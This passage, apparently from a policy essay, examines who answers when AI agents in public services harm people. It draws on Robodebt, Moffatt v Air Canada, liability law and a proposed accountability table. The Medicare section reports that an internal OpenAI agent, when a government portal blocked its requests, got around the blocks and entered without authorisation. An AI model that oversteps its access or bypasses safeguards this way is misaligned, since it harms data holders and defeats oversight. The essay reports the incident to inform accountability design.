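Refunds and compensation came sooner, but still slowly. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averages alone. It eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. In 2021 a court approved a class action settlement that added A$112 million (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*).

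The claimants later appealed, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered, so the average share would be A$3,800. Those who choose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Payments to people who want their losses assessed individually should start in mid-2028, so someone who received a false debt in 2016 could wait 12 years. Late registration closed in May 2026, and eligible people who missed it will get nothing from this settlement. Redress that depends on registration tends to miss people who have moved house or are wary of official letters.

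### Moffatt v Air Canada

Besides making false demands, as Robodebt did, an agency's software can harm people by giving them bad advice. The best-known ruling on such advice concerns an airline. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. According to another page of the website, the airline did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

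In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, ruled for Moffatt against Air Canada, which had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated part of the company's website as a separate legal entity. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that customers had no reason to check one page of the website against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

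The reasoning about the chatbot would apply naturally to a council, but the decision doesn't bind other courts and concerned a private firm. Claims against governments can be harder. In *Office of Personnel Management v Richmond* (1990), a retired US Navy welder asked federal staff how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. They gave him an out-of-date limit, and he lost six months of payments. The US Supreme Court held that wrong advice could not entitle him to money that Congress had not authorised.

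If a benefits agent misleads a citizen, the citizen may therefore have a valid complaint but no right to the benefit. An agency could reduce this unfairness by promising, as far as the law allows, not to reclaim money or charge penalties when someone followed its agent's advice.

### Who pays for a contractor's or supplier's mistake?

In English law, an organisation that hires a competent independent contractor is not usually liable for the contractor's negligence. *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) is an important exception. A ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson provided by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the council's duty of care was "non-delegable", so it could be liable if the people running the lesson had been negligent. The exception covers a vulnerable or dependent person, such as a pupil or patient, who is already in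 the organisation's care and cannot control how it performs its duty. The organisation must also have given the contractor part of that duty to perform.

A council tenant might not meet those conditions, but she probably doesn't need to. The repair duties in her tenancy, including the deadlines in Awaab's Law, belong to the landlord whoever does the work. The council has a defence if it used all reasonable endeavours to meet a deadline, but it would struggle to show this if it had relied on an agent it had never tested on emergencies.

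The US federal rule gives people less protection. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 makes the government liable for its employees' negligence, but not for its contractors'. The government may still be liable if it supervises a contractor's day-to-day work, or if its own employees were negligent. The Act does not mention software. Someone harmed by a federal AI agent would presumably have to show that an employee was careless in testing or supervising it, and the government could reply that choosing the agent was a policy decision, which the Act exempts from liability.

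A contract with an AI supplier can determine who ultimately bears the cost of harm. The supplier can promise to compensate the council for certain losses, carry insurance, report faults quickly and open its records to auditors. The contract can't give the supplier a power that the law reserves for officials, make the supplier accountable to voters, or remove the council's duties to its tenants, who never signed it.

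Even the cost can usually be passed on only in part, because suppliers cap their liability. Suppose the cap is one year's fee of £200,000, and the agent misreads a common phrase in 400 cases that cost the council £1,500 each to put right. The council bears at least £400,000 of the £600,000 total. It may also have to sue for the other £200,000, and Indiana's dispute with IBM lasted almost ten years. The council should therefore set the cap by estimating the cost of one mistake repeated across many cases, and pay tenants without waiting for the supplier.

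### The Medicare portal

Courts and auditors need records to divide responsibility for harm, and the company whose agent caused the harm may hold the best ones. Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, learned this in September 2026.

In June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into the agency's portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and when the portal blocked some of its requests, it found a way around the blocks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

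| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the breach during a review of past agent activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal |
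| 24 September | The government announces the breach |

The harm seems to have been small. According to OpenAI's email, the agent read parts of internal program files, obtained a file list and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". But the agency did not know about the breach for 12 weeks. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

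The agent was not working for the Australian government, so this was not a failure of a three-layer service. But a council that left all its logs with its AI supplier would be in a similar position. If it sought compensation for a mistake, it might depend on the supplier's account of what happened. The council should keep its own copy of the agent's log and also log every request at the tenancy database and the booking system, because those entries don't depend on the supplier.

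It should keep both for at least six years, the usual time limit for a tenant in England to sue for breach of contract. The contract should also require the supplier to phone a named official about any serious fault within a day, because an email to a public inbox can sit unread over a weekend.

### Would a verified identity help?

In *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, McMullen proposes giving every agent an identity that other systems can check. The identity would link the agent to an accountable person or institution and to a mandate that sets out its task, limits and end date. Systems would check the mandate whenever the agent tried to act, so if the council withdrew it, they would all refuse the agent at once. The agent would also leave a signed record of each step, which an auditor could verify without relying on the supplier.

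McMullen runs AmanTrue, a company that builds control and security infrastructure for AI agents, so she has a commercial interest in governments adopting such a system. The article includes no test results. She acknowledges that an agent with a valid credential can still be badly designed.

The proposal would suit the damp service fairly well. A contractor could confirm that an order came from the council's agent and that the agent had authority to place it. After a fault, the council could stop new orders everywhere without finding each login, though it would still have to cancel the orders already placed.

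It would have done less about the Medicare breach, which McMullen cites as a reason for keeping independent records. The OpenAI agent made the server carry out its instructions without an account or password, so it could also have bypassed an identity check. Credentials help to control agents that use the authorised route, but the agency still has to fix flaws that let agents avoid it. A signature also proves only that nobody has altered a record. If an agent misses earlier reports in a poor search and writes "no earlier reports", the signed record will still be wrong.

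### What does a citizen need?

A citizen first needs to know that software took part in the decision. In October 2025 Australia's information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, and only four disclosed that they did so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. A general statement on a website is not enough. The council should tell the tenant with the damp home, in its letter, that an agent suggested the priority and an official approved it.

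She also needs reasons she can check. "Our assessment is routine" gives her nothing to dispute. If the letter reads "we treated this as the condensation reported in January 2024", she can answer that the earlier problem was in the kitchen. The student with the Robodebt demand likewise needed to be told that the department had spread her wages across months when she had no job. Glenn found that many people did not realise the system would average their income.

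The person who hears her objection must be able to change the result and should not be the official who approved the original rating. Australia's aged-care assessors lost the power to change results.

The agency should not make a person's position worse while she waits for an answer. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that Services Australia neither start nor continue recovering a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows it to. Some people will dispute debts they owe to gain time, but a short delay harms a government much less than a wrong deduction harms someone living on benefits.

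The council should treat the damp case as urgent until someone has settled the dispute. Pausing the decision would be the wrong remedy, because it would leave the boy beside the mould.

One successful appeal should lead the agency to look for the same mistake elsewhere. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging a person's pay could not by itself prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept averaging other people's pay for two more years. Decisions at that level were not public, so other recipients could not easily learn that the argument had worked. The Royal Commission recommended publishing important decisions and bringing them to senior officials' attention.

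Appeals alone correct very few errors. If an agent makes the same mistake in 1,000 cases, 3 per cent of the people affected appeal and 70 per cent of the appeals succeed, the agency will correct 21 cases and leave 979 wrong. It should search for the other 979 and correct them without asking anyone to apply.

The Royal Commission also proposed a common legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Australia still had no such law in November 2026. The government had finished consulting on one in January 2025 but had not said when it would publish a draft. In September an independent MP, Kate Chaney, introduced a bill that would require notice, an explanation and a right to review, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*. Public bodies elsewhere can adopt these three measures without waiting for a law.

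### Who answers for each layer?

The table shows a proposed answer for the damp service. The council answers to the tenant in every row, and the last column shows who answers to the council. The final row covers failures that no single layer caused.

| Layer | Typical failure | Main check | Record the council holds | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Relies on the wrong record or misses an emergency, often in many similar cases | Tests on whole cases; random audits; limits built into its login | The tenant's own words, records opened, actions taken and software version | The senior official in charge of the service; the supplier, within the contract |
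| Human reviewer | Approves a tidy file that contains an error, or changes a correct result | Planted errors; some cases decided without the agent | What she saw, how long she had, her decision and her reason | The reviewer for carelessness; her manager for workload, training and authority |
| On-site contractor | Hides the symptom and leaves the cause, or claims for work not done | Inspection by someone the council chooses; a question to the tenant after six weeks | The exact order, photographs before covering up, and moisture readings | The firm's director; the council's contract manager for weak supervision |
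| Whole service | Small failures combine, or one corrected case leads to no others | Tracing a sample of cases from first message to dry wall | One case history, with every handover, override and appeal | The chief executive, who reports to elected councillors |
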